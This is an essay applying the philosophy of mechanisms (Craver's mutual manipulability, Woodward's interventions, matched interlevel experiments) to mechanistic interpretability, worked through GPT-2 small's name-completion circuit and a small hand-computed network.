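# Constitutive and causal relevance in mechanistic explanations of neural networks

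## Neural networks, circuits and two kinds of relevance

Constitutive relevance and causal relevance are two ways a part of a system can matter to what the system does. A part is constitutively relevant to a phenomenon if its activity belongs to the mechanism for that phenomenon, as the contraction of heart muscle belongs to the pumping of blood. One thing is causally relevant to another if the two are distinct and intervening on the first would change the second. Philosophers developed the distinction with biology and neuroscience in mind, but it also applies to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains trained neural networks by what happens inside them. Researchers in this field say that a small set of components "implements" a task or is "responsible for" a behaviour, and either phrase could describe constitutive or causal relevance.

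GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, usually continues "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) presented a well-known circuit, a small subset of the model's components, that performs this task. Its main components are attention heads, which move information from one place in the sentence to another. "Name mover heads" copy the right name to the output, and "S-inhibition heads" keep the name mover heads from copying the repeated name.

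Someone who accepts this claim may mean that the heads are parts of whatever performs the completion, as pistons are parts of an engine, or that they are causes of the output, so that interfering with them would change the word produced. One can hold the second view without the first. GPT-2 small also has an embedding matrix, a table that turns words into numbers, and scrambling it would also stop the model from producing "Mary". The published circuit consists only of heads, but the experiments behind it concentrated on attention heads and never tested the embedding matrix, so its absence from the circuit doesn't show that it is outside the mechanism.

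The field has no settled usage that decides between the two readings. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, explicitly state the causal reading, on which the aim is to find components whose activations are causally responsible for specific behaviours. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) observes that interpretability researchers do not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description", and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that "mechanism" and "circuit" can stand for different quantities in different papers. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, favour a meaning from causality research, where a mechanism is a causal chain from a cause to an effect. A link in such a chain is both a part of the chain and a cause of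 its final effect, which suggests that the two readings may be closer than they first appear.

### Inside the network

A neural network does arithmetic in layers of units. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. This function is often ReLU(n) = max(0, n), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the unit's activation. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, while the activations vary with the input.

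GPT-2 small is a transformer, the usual design for language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each position in the text. Every layer reads from these streams and adds its results back to them. Within a layer, an attention head computes, for each position, how much weight to give to that position and the ones before it. It then adds a transformed mixture of the information from those positions to the stream at the current position. A name mover head can thus copy "Mary" from near the beginning of the sentence into the stream at the end. An S-inhibition head writes into the same final stream and thereby changes how much weight the name mover head gives to each position.

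A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that, according to the researchers who propose it, performs a given task. Some definitions are stricter. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), for example, requires a circuit to fully recreate the model's input-output behaviour without the rest of the network.

Researchers find circuits mostly by interfering with components and watching the output. In ablation they replace a component's activity with zero, with its average over many inputs, or with its value on an unrelated input. In activation patching they run the network on one input and swap in the activity that the component had on another input of their choosing, for instance a sentence in which John and Mary have changed places. Mueller and colleagues write the resulting measure, the indirect effect, as

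IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂)).

Here x is the input, z is the component's activity and m is some measure of the output, such as how strongly the model prefers "Mary" to "John". In an ordinary run, z takes the value z₁, and z₂ is the replacement. The word "do" means that the researcher sets z to the given value rather than observing it. A large indirect effect is evidence that the output depends on the component. A small effect is harder to interpret because *Interpretability in the Wild* also describes backup name mover heads, which normally do not move the name but take over when an experimenter knocks out the regular ones.

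### Mechanisms and what they explain

Philosophers proposed many definitions of "mechanism" in the early 2000s, and now broadly share a deliberately minimal one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose activities and interactions, through their organisation, are responsible for that phenomenon. By convention, Ψ stands for the phenomenon, which is the behaviour of the whole, and Φ stands for the activity of a part.

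Every mechanism is a mechanism *for* something. *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (Craver, Glennan and Povich, 2021) gives the example of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which backs away when something touches its head. Certain neurons and muscles belong to the mechanism for backing away, and many other parts of the worm do not. Likewise, a circuit in GPT-2 small is a circuit for a particular behaviour, such as completing this kind of sentence, and one has to specify the behaviour before asking what belongs to the circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) concludes that a sharp opposition between behavioural and mechanistic research is misleading. The name-completion task shows why the description of the behaviour matters. In tests reported in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), GPT-2 small got 79.7% of the sentences right. "Completing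 the sentence with the right name" therefore covers about four fifths of the cases that "completing the sentence" covers, and the two may not have the same mechanism.

The phrase "responsible for" in the definition can be read in two ways, which correspond to a distinction the philosopher Wesley Salmon drew in 1984. An etiological explanation cites the earlier causes of a thing, while a constitutive explanation describes what happens inside it. For example, we can explain a balloon's expansion etiologically by saying that someone heated it, or constitutively by saying that the molecules inside move faster and strike the skin harder. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates the distinction with two questions about memory. The etiological question is how children develop the ability to recall episodes from their lives, and the constitutive question is how people encode such episodes.

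For a neural network, the developmental question is about training. Most interpretability work skips it, as *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* points out, and describes the mechanisms of the trained network. Explanations of a trained network can still be either etiological or constitutive, and the same heads can appear in both. If we ask why the word "Mary" appeared on a particular occasion, we can give an etiological answer by citing the prompt and the activity of the heads, which both came before the word. If we ask how GPT-2 small completes such sentences, the answer is constitutive, because the activity of the heads is part of what we are explaining. Much of the ambiguity in circuit claims comes from not stating which question is being asked.

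In a bottling plant, for example, a machine presses caps onto bottles and a power line supplies electricity. Removing the machine or cutting the power line stops the output of capped bottles, so both are causally relevant to it. But an engineer who explains how the plant caps bottles will describe the machine as a step in the process and treat the electricity supply, if it comes up at all, as something the process needs in order to run, which philosophers call a standing condition. The engineer can't tell which is the step and which is the standing condition just by removing each one and checking the output.

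### Ideal interventions

Causal relevance in this literature rests on the philosopher James Woodward's account of intervention. If C causes E, then changing C in the right way should be a way of changing E. The difficulty is specifying the right way, since an action that changes C may also affect E by other means. Suppose a doctor gives patients a useless drug and they recover because being treated raises their hopes. Giving them the drug led to their recovery, but through their hopes rather than through any effect of the drug itself.

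An ideal intervention rules this out. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* sets out, an intervention I on a variable X with respect to a variable Y must meet four conditions:

1. I alone fixes the value of X, and so cuts X off from its usual causes.
2. I does not cause Y by a route that bypasses X.
3. I does not itself come from anything that affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
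4. I leaves every other cause of Y as it was, apart from those that lie on the path from I through X to Y.

X is causally relevant to Y if some intervention of this kind on X would change Y. The trial of the useless drug violates the second condition.

Biologists can rarely be sure that they have met all four conditions. This is easy in a neural network, because a researcher can overwrite one activation with a chosen number and change nothing except what the network then computes from it. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) emphasize in *Causal Abstraction* that networks, unlike brains or economies, allow perfectly precise measurement and manipulation of their smallest variables. Claims of causal relevance are therefore about as secure in this field as they are anywhere.

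Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that ablating or patching a component can establish that a behaviour depends on it, but the result can fit several accounts of what the component does. In their example from neuroscience, when experimenters suddenly silence a particular brain region in a zebra finch, its singing breaks down at once. When they destroy the region permanently, the song suffers for a while and then recovers. The effects differ because sudden silencing also upsets the circuits downstream. The region is causally relevant to the song, since interfering with it changed the singing, but it would be rash to conclude that its role is to produce the song.

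### Wholes that depend on their parts

Most of the trouble in applying Woodward's account to parts and wholes comes from supervenience. A set of properties A supervenes on a set B if no two things can differ in A without differing in B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* illustrates this with a forger who copies a painting molecule for molecule. The copy may differ from the original in price and authorship, but it cannot differ in the arrangement of colours on the canvas, because that arrangement supervenes on the molecules. The dependence need not hold in the other direction, since one could move a molecule without visibly changing the picture.

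What a mechanism does as a whole supervenes in the same way on what its parts do and how they are organised. This dependence is not causation. Following the philosopher David Lewis, Craver and colleagues hold that a cause and its effect must be distinct, non-overlapping events. Their example is a nerve impulse, in which the voltage across the cell membrane rises to a peak and then falls. The rise causes the peak and the fall, but it does not cause the impulse, because it is the first part of the impulse and would have to cause itself. Similarly, a name mover head's activity causes the word that ends the sentence, but it is part of the process of completing the sentence and so does not cause that process.

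This makes it hard to see how anyone could intervene on a whole with respect to one of its parts. Changing how the network completes the sentence means changing the activity of at least one component. If that component is the one under study, its change is part of the change to the whole, not an effect of it. Carl Craver's 2007 criterion for constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, requires interventions on the whole as well as on the part, and critics have raised this difficulty against it.

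### A network small enough to compute by hand

Arguments of this kind are easier to check on a system in which every activation can be inspected. Geiger and colleagues built one by hand for the "hierarchical equality" task. The input is two pairs of objects. The correct answer is "same relation" if both pairs match or neither does, and "different relation" if only one pair matches. Their network has eight input numbers, two for each object. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) reduced it to thirteen variables, with one number for each object.

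The inputs are x1, x2, x3 and x4, where x1 and x2 form the first pair and x3 and x4 the second. The first hidden layer takes differences within each pair:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
- h3 = ReLU(x3 − x4)
- h4 = ReLU(x4 − x3)

At most one of h1 and h2 is above zero, so their sum is |x1 − x2|, the size of the difference within the first pair. Likewise h3 + h4 = |x3 − x4|. The second hidden layer compares the two sizes and also passes each of them on:

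- g1 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4)
- g2 = ReLU(h3 + h4 − h1 − h2)
- g3 = h1 + h2
- g4 = h3 + h4

The output is

Y = ReLU(g1 + g2 − 0.99g3 − 0.99g4),

and the answer is "same relation" if Y ≤ 0. Since ReLU never gives a negative number, that amounts to Y = 0.

| Input | h1, h2, h3, h4 | g1, g2, g3, g4 | Sum before the last ReLU | Y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | same relation |
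| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | different relation |
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | −1.98 | 0 | same relation |

The two 0.99 weights are negative here, although Geiger, Harding and Icard print them as +0.99. Positive weights would give Y = 1.98 for (1, 0, 1, 0), which is the wrong answer. The formula that Geiger and colleagues give for the original network subtracts both terms, which makes all three answers correct. The rule that Y ≤ 0 means "same relation" comes from the shorter paper. Under the original paper's rule, a positive output means "True", which contradicts its own formula.

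The weight is 0.99 rather than 1 so that the network can signal a mismatch when only one pair differs. If that pair differs by d, the sum before the last ReLU is d − 0.99d, or 0.01d, which is positive. With a weight of 1, the sum would be zero. When both pairs differ, by d and by a smaller or equal amount e, the sum is 0.01d − 1.99e, which is positive only if d is more than 199 times e.

If the inputs are only 0 or 1, the network does not need g3 and g4, because g1 + g2 is already 1 when exactly one pair matches and 0 otherwise. They become necessary with inputs such as (2, 0, 1, 0). Both pairs differ there, but by unequal amounts, so g1 + g2 is 1, and only the subtraction brings Y back to 0. Whether g3 and g4 contribute to the correct answer therefore depends on which inputs the phenomenon includes.

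Supervenience in the network also runs in one direction only, since the parts can differ while the output stays the same. The inputs (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0) both give Y = 0.01, but h1 is active in the first case and h2 in the second.

If we ablate h1 on the input (1, 0, 0, 0) by setting it to zero, then g1 and g3 are zero as well, Y drops from 0.01 to 0, and the answer flips to "same relation". This is an ideal intervention on h1 with respect to Y, and it shows that h1 is causally relevant to Y. Setting x1 to zero has the same indirect effect of 0.01. The change in Y therefore doesn't distinguish x1, which is an input to the network, from h1, which is a step in how the network processes that input.

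## The mutual manipulability criterion and why it fails as stated

Ablation alone cannot distinguish a step such as h1 from an input such as x1. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Craver proposed adding a test in the opposite direction, from the whole to the part. His criterion, mutual manipulability, became the dominant account of constitutive relevance, and much of the later literature is about repairing or replacing it.

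Craver writes S for a system and X for one of its parts, and so speaks of S's Ψ-ing and X's Φ-ing. X's Φ-ing is constitutively relevant to S's Ψ-ing if three conditions hold:

1. Parthood: X is a part of S.
2. Bottom-up: some ideal intervention on X's Φ-ing changes S's Ψ-ing.
3. Top-down: some ideal intervention on S's Ψ-ing changes X's Φ-ing.

Under a separate clause, a part is irrelevant if neither manipulation works. In Craver and colleagues' restatement of the criterion, the manipulations must work in the conditions relevant to the request for explanation, so a part that affects the system only during a building fire does not count as relevant.

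Craver took the two manipulations from laboratory practice. Cells in a rat's hippocampus fire as the rat moves through particular places, and damage to the hippocampus makes the rat worse at navigating a maze. Recording the cells while the rat explores is a top-down experiment, and damaging them is a bottom-up one. Neuroscientists treat the two results together as evidence that the hippocampus belongs to the mechanism for spatial memory.

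The criterion requires parthood because separate things can also change each other. A thermostat affects the temperature of a room and the temperature affects the thermostat, but neither is part of the other. Parthood alone would include irrelevant parts, such as a car's hubcaps, which do nothing to make it run.

In the small network, h1 passes both tests. Ablating it can flip the answer, and switching the network from (0, 0, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 0, 0) raises h1 from 0 to 1. But x1 also passes both tests, so only the parthood condition can exclude it. That condition excludes x1 only if a network's inputs are not among its parts, and Craver's criterion presupposes answers to such questions.

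### What the criterion should exclude

Craver wanted to distinguish the components of a mechanism from mere correlates, sterile effects and background conditions. A sterile effect is something the mechanism produces that contributes nothing to the phenomenon. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, highlight his example of blood flow, which increases in parts of the brain when someone performs a cognitive task. MRI scanners detect the increase, so the top-down test succeeds. But preventing the increase would not prevent the person from performing the task, so the bottom-up test fails, and Craver concludes that the increase is not part of the mechanism.

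The example works only because the candidate is the *increase* in blood flow. The brain's blood supply is a background condition, and its results are the reverse of those for the increase. Cutting it off would stop the task, but the brain receives blood whether or not anyone is performing a task.

Both kinds of impostor are easy to build into the small network. Suppose we add a unit d that copies h1 and has no outgoing connections. It rises and falls with h1, but no change to d affects Y, so d is a sterile effect. The 0.99 weights behave like a background condition. The correct answers depend on them, but no input changes them. (Retraining would change them, but whether retraining is a top-down experiment depends on what one takes the whole to be.)

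A working part can easily look sterile if we test it in only one way. If the inputs are all 0 or 1, setting g3 to zero never changes the answer. But if we set g3 to 1 on the input (0, 0, 1, 0), Y falls from 0.01 to 0 and the answer flips to "same relation". Craver's bottom-up condition allows for this, since the intervention may either stimulate or inhibit the part.

### When only one manipulation works

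Let B mean that the bottom-up manipulation works, T that the top-down manipulation works, and R that the part is constitutively relevant. For anything that is a part of the system, Craver's two clauses are

(B and T) → R

(not B and not T) → not R.

Neither clause covers a part for which only one manipulation works. Craver and colleagues accept this and say that relevance is indeterminate in such cases. They say their critics misplace a negation by reading the second clause as "not (B and T) → not R". That version would make the criterion both sufficient and necessary, because a part that failed either test would be irrelevant.

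Craver's wording supports his view that the criterion is sufficient but not necessary. He states it with "if" or "when", never "only if", and gives counterexamples to the idea that every component must satisfy it. But the increase in blood flow passes the top-down test and fails the bottom-up one, while the blood supply does the opposite. Taken literally, the criterion excludes neither, although Craver designed it to exclude both. He rules out the increase in blood flow because it fails the bottom-up test, which his irrelevance clause does not justify. Baumgartner and Casini use passages like this one to argue that his use of the criterion requires it to be necessary as well as sufficient.

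They also note that Craver wanted the criterion to support explanations that describe all and only the relevant components, but a sufficient condition cannot rule out irrelevant ones. Suppose a researcher publishes a circuit of five heads and the criterion confirms three of them. If the criterion is merely sufficient, failing to confirm the other two is not evidence against them, and the researcher may keep listing them. To remove a head, the researcher needs a condition that every component must meet. The irrelevance clause provides one by requiring every component to pass at least one of the two tests, but this requirement is too weak to exclude the blood flow.

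Craver and colleagues seem to be right about what Craver wrote, but he seems to have needed the stronger criterion that Baumgartner and Casini describe. Redundancy would be a problem for that criterion. A regular name mover head could fail the bottom-up test even though it moves the name in every normal run, because the backup heads can compensate when it is knocked out. Craver answers that the experimenter must prevent such compensation, for instance by knocking out the backups too. That is reasonable, but it requires knowing about the backups.

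Irrelevance is hard to establish even under the weaker clause. One successful experiment shows that a manipulation is possible, but showing that a part is irrelevant requires ruling out every possible intervention in either direction. Baumgartner and Gebharter (2016) note in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness* that this takes either a theoretical argument or an inference from many failures. The theoretical argument is trivial for the unit d, since nothing takes its activity as input, but few components of GPT-2 small allow such a simple argument.

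### Why no ideal intervention on a whole can work

A more serious objection concerns the top-down condition, and it applies whether the criterion is merely sufficient or also necessary. Romero (2015), in *Why There Isn't Inter-Level Causation in Mechanisms*, presents this objection as a tension among three popular views: Woodward's theory of causation, Craver's criterion, and the view that wholes and their parts do not cause each other. Any two of these seem to imply that the third is false.

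Baumgartner and Gebharter derive the conflict in detail using the example of *Mimosa*, a plant that folds its leaves when touched. Certain cells release potassium ions, the pressure inside the cells drops, and the tissue collapses. By Craver's criterion, the potassium release is a constituent of the folding if blocking the release changes the folding and some ideal intervention on the folding changes the release. Touching the plant looks like an ideal intervention on the folding.

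Let Ψ be the folding, let Φ₁, Φ₂ and Φ₃ be the activities of the parts, and let I be the touch, or anything else that is supposed to be an ideal intervention on Ψ. The argument then runs as follows:

1. I causes a change in Ψ, since otherwise it would not be an intervention on Ψ.
2. Ψ supervenes on the activities of the parts, so whenever Ψ changes, at least one of them changes too. Call it Φⱼ.
3. Changing I therefore changes Φⱼ, which on Woodward's theory makes I a cause of Φⱼ.
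4. There are three ways for I to cause both. It could affect Φⱼ through Ψ (I → Ψ → Φⱼ), affect Ψ through Φⱼ (I → Φⱼ → Ψ), or affect each by a route of its own.
5. Either chain would require causation between a whole and its part. If constitution is not causation, there is none, so I must affect Ψ and Φⱼ by separate routes.
6. An ideal intervention on Ψ with respect to Φⱼ cannot affect Φⱼ by a route that bypasses Ψ. So I is not an ideal intervention on Ψ with respect to Φⱼ.

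The experiment cannot satisfy the top-down condition even if the part under study is not Φⱼ but another one. If that part changes when I does, the same argument applies to it. If it does not change, I may be an ideal intervention on Ψ with respect to it, but the top-down test has failed.

The small network shows both outcomes. If we change its behaviour by switching the input from (0, 0, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 0, 0), h1 rises because x1 has risen, and the run as a whole need not act on it. We could instead leave the input alone and overwrite Y with 0.01. This changes the answer without affecting h1 by a separate path, but h1 stays at zero, so we learn nothing about whether it is a component.

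Philosophers call an intervention "fat-handed" if it affects its target by more than one route. A more precise intervention usually solves the problem. For example, a drug that kills cancer cells may also damage healthy ones, and chemists can look for a drug that does not. But no intervention, however precise, could change how a plant folds its leaves without also changing something in the leaves.

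Nothing satisfies the mutual manipulability criterion, and the consequence depends on whether the criterion is a necessary or only a sufficient condition for constitutive relevance. If it is necessary, then nothing is a constituent of anything, and mechanistic explanation has no subject matter. If it is only sufficient, it is consistent but useless, because it never identifies a constituent.

The bottom-up condition is easier to defend, although the critics disagree about how much easier. Supervenience does not prevent a part from changing while the whole stays the same, and Baumgartner and Gebharter's proof concerns only interventions on wholes. For Romero, interventions on parts are fat-handed as well. Krickel (2018), in *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance*, identifies this disagreement as a main difference between the two accounts. It affects how one describes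 an ablation. Setting h1 to zero is an ideal intervention with respect to the output Y, but not obviously with respect to the whole run from input to output, because the activity of h1 is part of that run.

Craver and colleagues show that the criterion faces the same problem even without supervenience, if one assumes only that the part's activity is contained in the activity of the whole.

### Accepting that constitution is causation

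The fifth step of the argument assumes that constitution is not causation. Bert Leuridan had argued in 2012 that Craver is not entitled to this assumption. Craver's criterion requires successful ideal interventions in both directions, which on Woodward's theory means that a whole and its components cause each other. Leuridan accepts this implication and, as Baumgartner and Gebharter report his view, distinguishes two kinds of causal relevance, one within a level and one between levels.

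This blocks the impossibility argument. If wholes can cause changes in their parts, an intervention on the whole can again affect a part through the chain I → Ψ → Φⱼ. But the view also implies a causal loop between the phenomenon and each of its constituents, with instantaneous influence in both directions.

Craver and Bechtel (2007) had already explained in *Top-down causation without top-down causes* why such loops are hard to accept. They appeal to the principle that causes and effects must be distinct, and they also discuss the order of events. Suppose that a part's state at a given moment causes the whole's state at that same moment, and that the whole's state in turn causes the part's. Then neither can get into its state until the other has. If the influence takes time instead, the circle disappears, but the dependence still runs both ways. Causal relations usually run one way. For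 example, the height of the sun determines the length of a shadow, but changing the shadow does not change the sun's height.

Craver and Bechtel concede that none of this is decisive, since one could always stretch the concept of causation, but they doubt that doing so would be worthwhile. They illustrate why with an example from the philosopher Patricia Churchland. The heat of food is the motion of its molecules, but a cookbook author wrote that microwave ovens speed up the molecules, which then rub against each other and produce heat by friction. The author had already described the heat by saying that the molecules sped up, and then added friction as its cause.

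Leuridan's position is consistent and applies Woodward's theory literally. But it is less useful for deciding whether a name mover head is part of the mechanism or merely a cause of the output. It makes every constituent a cause of the phenomenon, so we would still need another way to distinguish this kind of causation from the ordinary kind.

### Relaxing the definition of an intervention

Woodward responded by revising his original definition, which creates difficulties for all properties that supervene on others, not just for mechanisms. The temperature of a pan, for example, supervenes on the motions of its molecules, so nobody can raise the temperature while holding those motions fixed. If we had to do so to show that the temperature cooks an egg, we could never show it. In *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, Woodward (2011) wants to allow supervening properties to have effects even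 if they are not identical to the properties that realise them.

He therefore makes exceptions for supervenience. For an intervention I on X with respect to Y, there are three changes:

- I may affect Y by a route that bypasses X, provided the route goes through something related to X by supervenience.
- I may be correlated with other causes of Y, provided they lie on a route of that kind.
- In testing whether X causes Y, one need not hold fixed anything related to X or Y by supervenience.

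Woodward does not state the third change as a full definition of causation, so Baumgartner and Gebharter reconstruct one from what he says. Under the new rules, touching the *Mimosa* counts as an intervention on the folding with respect to the potassium release. The touch affects the release directly, but the rules allow this because the release belongs to the supervenience base of the folding. Both of Craver's manipulations are therefore possible under these rules.

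These interventions also become evidence of causation. If intervening on the folding changes the potassium release and intervening on the release changes the folding, each causes the other by the relaxed definition. Anyone who also holds that constitution is not causation contradicts themselves. Woodward's revision thus makes the interventions possible but brings back Leuridan's conclusion.

Under the relaxed definition, wholes also count as having the causal powers of their parts. One example is the combined activity of h1 and the idle unit d, which is the sum h1 + d. On the input (0, 0, 0, 0), setting h1 to 1 increases this sum and raises Y from 0 to 0.01. This is not an ideal intervention on the sum under the original definition, because h1 affects Y without going through the sum. It is one under the relaxed definition, so the sum counts as a cause of Y even though d does nothing. This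 is a problem for constitutive relevance, where the question is whether a part such as d contributed. A defender might reply that we say a painted brick broke a window even though the paint did not help, but that is a fair comparison only if we are asking whether the whole had an effect.

Baumgartner and Gebharter try to keep the relaxed interventions and avoid the contradiction by adding a condition about time. For X to cause Y, some intervention must change X strictly before Y changes. The folding and the potassium release overlap in time, so they no longer count as causing each other, and the account becomes consistent.

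But it makes the experiments much weaker evidence. Every manipulation that changes both the whole and the part is a common cause of the two, which is enough to explain why they change together. A touch with unrelated effects on the leaves and the cells would produce the same data. Baumgartner and Gebharter suggest a longer series of experiments. If every cause of the folding that anyone finds also changes something in the cells, constitution explains why none affects the folding alone. This inference is sensible, but it needs more than Craver's pair of experiments, and a later counterexample could always overturn it.

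### Top-down experiments without top-down causes

Craver and Bechtel propose that an apparent case of top-down causation is an ordinary causal process combined with a relation of constitution. Their own explanation of top-down experiments therefore needs neither new rules for interventions nor causation between levels. In their main example, a man called Hal starts a game of tennis, and his muscle cells then begin to use more glucose. Playing tennis, an activity of the whole man, seems to have caused a change in his cells.

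Nerve signals reach Hal's muscles, and the muscle cells break down ATP, the molecule that supplies them with energy, into ADP. The additional ADP allows a chain of reactions that eventually draws in more glucose. Each step causes the next. The nerve signals and contractions are part of Hal's playing tennis, so they are not effects of it. The whole changes when some of its parts change, and those parts then cause changes in other parts. After describing these steps, we have no further influence of the game on the cells to explain.

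The same analysis applies to the network. When we switch the input from (0, 0, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 0, 0), the rise in h1 is part of the network's new behaviour, and it causes g1 and g3 to rise. We can say that changing the network's behaviour changed g1, but this is shorthand for saying that the rise in h1 changed it.

This makes good sense of what experimenters do, but it does not satisfy the top-down condition as Craver stated it. The condition requires an ideal intervention on the whole, and on Craver and Bechtel's analysis experimenters intervene only on something that sets the whole going. Craver hints at the same idea in his book, where he writes that one intervenes on a system's behaviour by providing the conditions under which it regularly occurs. A researcher who gives GPT-2 small a sentence about John and Mary and records a name mover head does this. The prompt and the head's activity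 are distinct, so Woodward's original rules allow the prompt to cause the activity, and supervenience creates no difficulty.

Craver and colleagues adopted this reading in 2021. They dropped the requirement to intervene on the whole and replaced mutual manipulability with matched interlevel experiments, which test whether a part lies causally between the input and the output.

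## Constitution as lying causally between input and output

The idea behind that revision goes back to Harinen (2014), who argued in *Mutual manipulability and causal inbetweenness* that Craver's pair of experiments involves three variables rather than two. In a bicycle's brakes, for example, changing the braking by squeezing the levers moves the cables, and preventing the cables from moving changes the braking.

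"The braking" refers to two different things in these tests. Squeezing the levers manipulates how the braking starts, while holding a cable still and watching the bicycle roll on shows how it ends. Harinen therefore treats the phenomenon as a causal path from an input, Ψin, to an output, Ψout, with the components in between. The cable is not part of the squeeze or of the slowing down, so ordinary interventions can show its causal connection to each. Harinen accepts that this makes the relation between a mechanism and each component causal. Only the relation between the mechanism and all its components together remains non-causal.

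Craver and colleagues build on this proposal. They think much of the earlier confusion came from the usual diagram of a mechanism, in which a system with a sharp boundary contains its parts. Some mechanisms, such as the erosion of a riverbank, have no clearly bounded system that acts. The diagram also mixes the parts of a thing, which exist alongside each other, with the parts of a process, which happen one after another. In their new diagram, a tap on the worm's head is Ψin, its backward movement is Ψout, and Ψ-ing is the process that leads from one to the other. This process may branch and rejoin, and the same part may contribute at several stages, as the heart does in the circulation of blood.

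The impossibility argument against interventions on wholes no longer applies, because the experimenter intervenes on Ψin, which lies outside the process. The effect then travels along I → Ψin → … → Φ → … → Ψout. The revision also makes Craver's parthood condition unnecessary, because if S is the name for everything involved in Ψ-ing, each component is trivially a part of S.

### The four conditions of matched interlevel experiments

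To establish that a part X and its activity Φ are constitutively relevant to Ψ-ing, Craver and colleagues hold that four results are jointly sufficient:

1. Inhibition: if the experimenter brings about Ψin but prevents or reduces X's Φ-ing, Ψout changes or does not occur.
2. Stimulation: if the experimenter makes X Φ directly, Ψout occurs.
3. Detection: if the experimenter brings about Ψin and Ψout follows, X's Φ-ing occurs too.
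4. Matching: the activity in the first two experiments is of the same kind as in the third, and its values fall within an overlapping range.

In the worm, a neuron called ALML responds to touch on the head. A researcher can remove it and see whether a tap still makes the worm reverse, stimulate it with an electric current and see whether the worm reverses without a tap, and record from it while tapping the head.

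The matching condition is needed because a word like "activation" can refer to different kinds of activity. Suppose a tap makes a neuron fire in oscillating bursts, but the researcher stimulates it with a steady train of 80 spikes per second. The worm may reverse both times, but the experiments have not shown that the bursts contribute to the reversal. The amount of activity can also differ. Strong enough stimulation can kill the ALML neuron. Brushing the worm's head with a hair also makes the neuron fire faster, but the firing rates are too low to kill it.

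In the small network, let Ψin be the input (1, 0, 0, 0) and Ψout the answer "different relation". The unit h1 then meets all four conditions:

| Condition | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inhibition | Present (1, 0, 0, 0) and set h1 to 0 | Y falls from 0.01 to 0, and the answer flips to "same relation" |
| Stimulation | Present (0, 0, 0, 0) and set h1 to 1 | Y rises from 0 to 0.01, and the answer flips to "different relation" |
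| Detection | Present (1, 0, 0, 0) and record h1 | h1 is 1, and the answer is "different relation" |
| Matching | Compare the values of h1 | Stimulation sets h1 to the value recorded in detection, and inhibition removes that value |

This test distinguishes h1 from the input x1, which ablation alone could not do. To run the inhibition experiment on x1, we would have to present (1, 0, 0, 0) while setting x1 to 0, which is a contradiction. Because x1 is part of Ψin, where the process starts, it does not lie between the start and the end. This result depends on where we place the start. If we instead took the objects as the input, and a camera measured them to supply the four numbers, x1 would lie between the objects and the answer.

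The network also shows why the values have to match. If the inputs are all 0 or 1, h1 is never above 1. Overwriting h1 with 200 on the input (1, 0, 1, 0) makes g1 equal to 199. The sum before the last ReLU is then 199 − 0.99 × 201, or 0.01, so the answer changes from "same relation" to "different relation". This is a causal effect of h1, but it plays no part in how the network handles inputs of 0 and 1.

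### Components that the test misses

Craver and colleagues call the four conditions sufficient but not necessary, because some components do not meet them. In one of their examples, both kidneys normally regulate the concentration of the blood plasma. If a surgeon removes one, the other compensates, and the concentration stays the same unless the body is under unusual strain. The inhibition experiment therefore fails for each kidney, although both are components.

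The other example is the bottom bracket of a bicycle, the part of the frame assembly that holds the spindle between the pedal cranks. Let pushing the pedals be Ψin and moving forward Ψout. The spindle turns when the rider pedals, and turning it directly drives the bicycle, so the spindle can pass the test. The bracket meets the inhibition condition, since removing it stops the bicycle from moving. But the bracket is not active, so nobody can drive the bicycle by stimulating it, and pedalling does not change it. It has to stay the same for the spindle to turn. Craver and colleagues nevertheless count the bracket as a component and say that every known mechanism needs stable structures of this kind as standing conditions. The weights of a trained network seem to have a similar role.

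The test also leaves out other kinds of evidence that Craver and colleagues mention, including correlations, the order of events and spatial facts, such as whether two neurons share a synapse. Aizawa (2025), in *Manipulationist New Mechanism*, objects that the account covers only experiments that connect levels, and leaves no room for scientists to combine these with experiments within a single level. For example, physiologists could measure the nerve impulse, or action potential, accurately before they could detect the ion movements that produce it, so they had no top-down results to match with bottom-up ones. The objection is serious if the four conditions are supposed to describe how scientists usually find components, but less serious if they only describe one kind of evidence that would be enough.

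The test also cannot exclude anything, because it has no separate clause for irrelevance. The idle unit d meets the detection condition but fails the inhibition and stimulation conditions. But a kidney also fails inhibition, and the bracket fails stimulation, so failing a condition does not rule d out as a component. Baumgartner and Casini consider this a major loss compared with the 2007 criterion.

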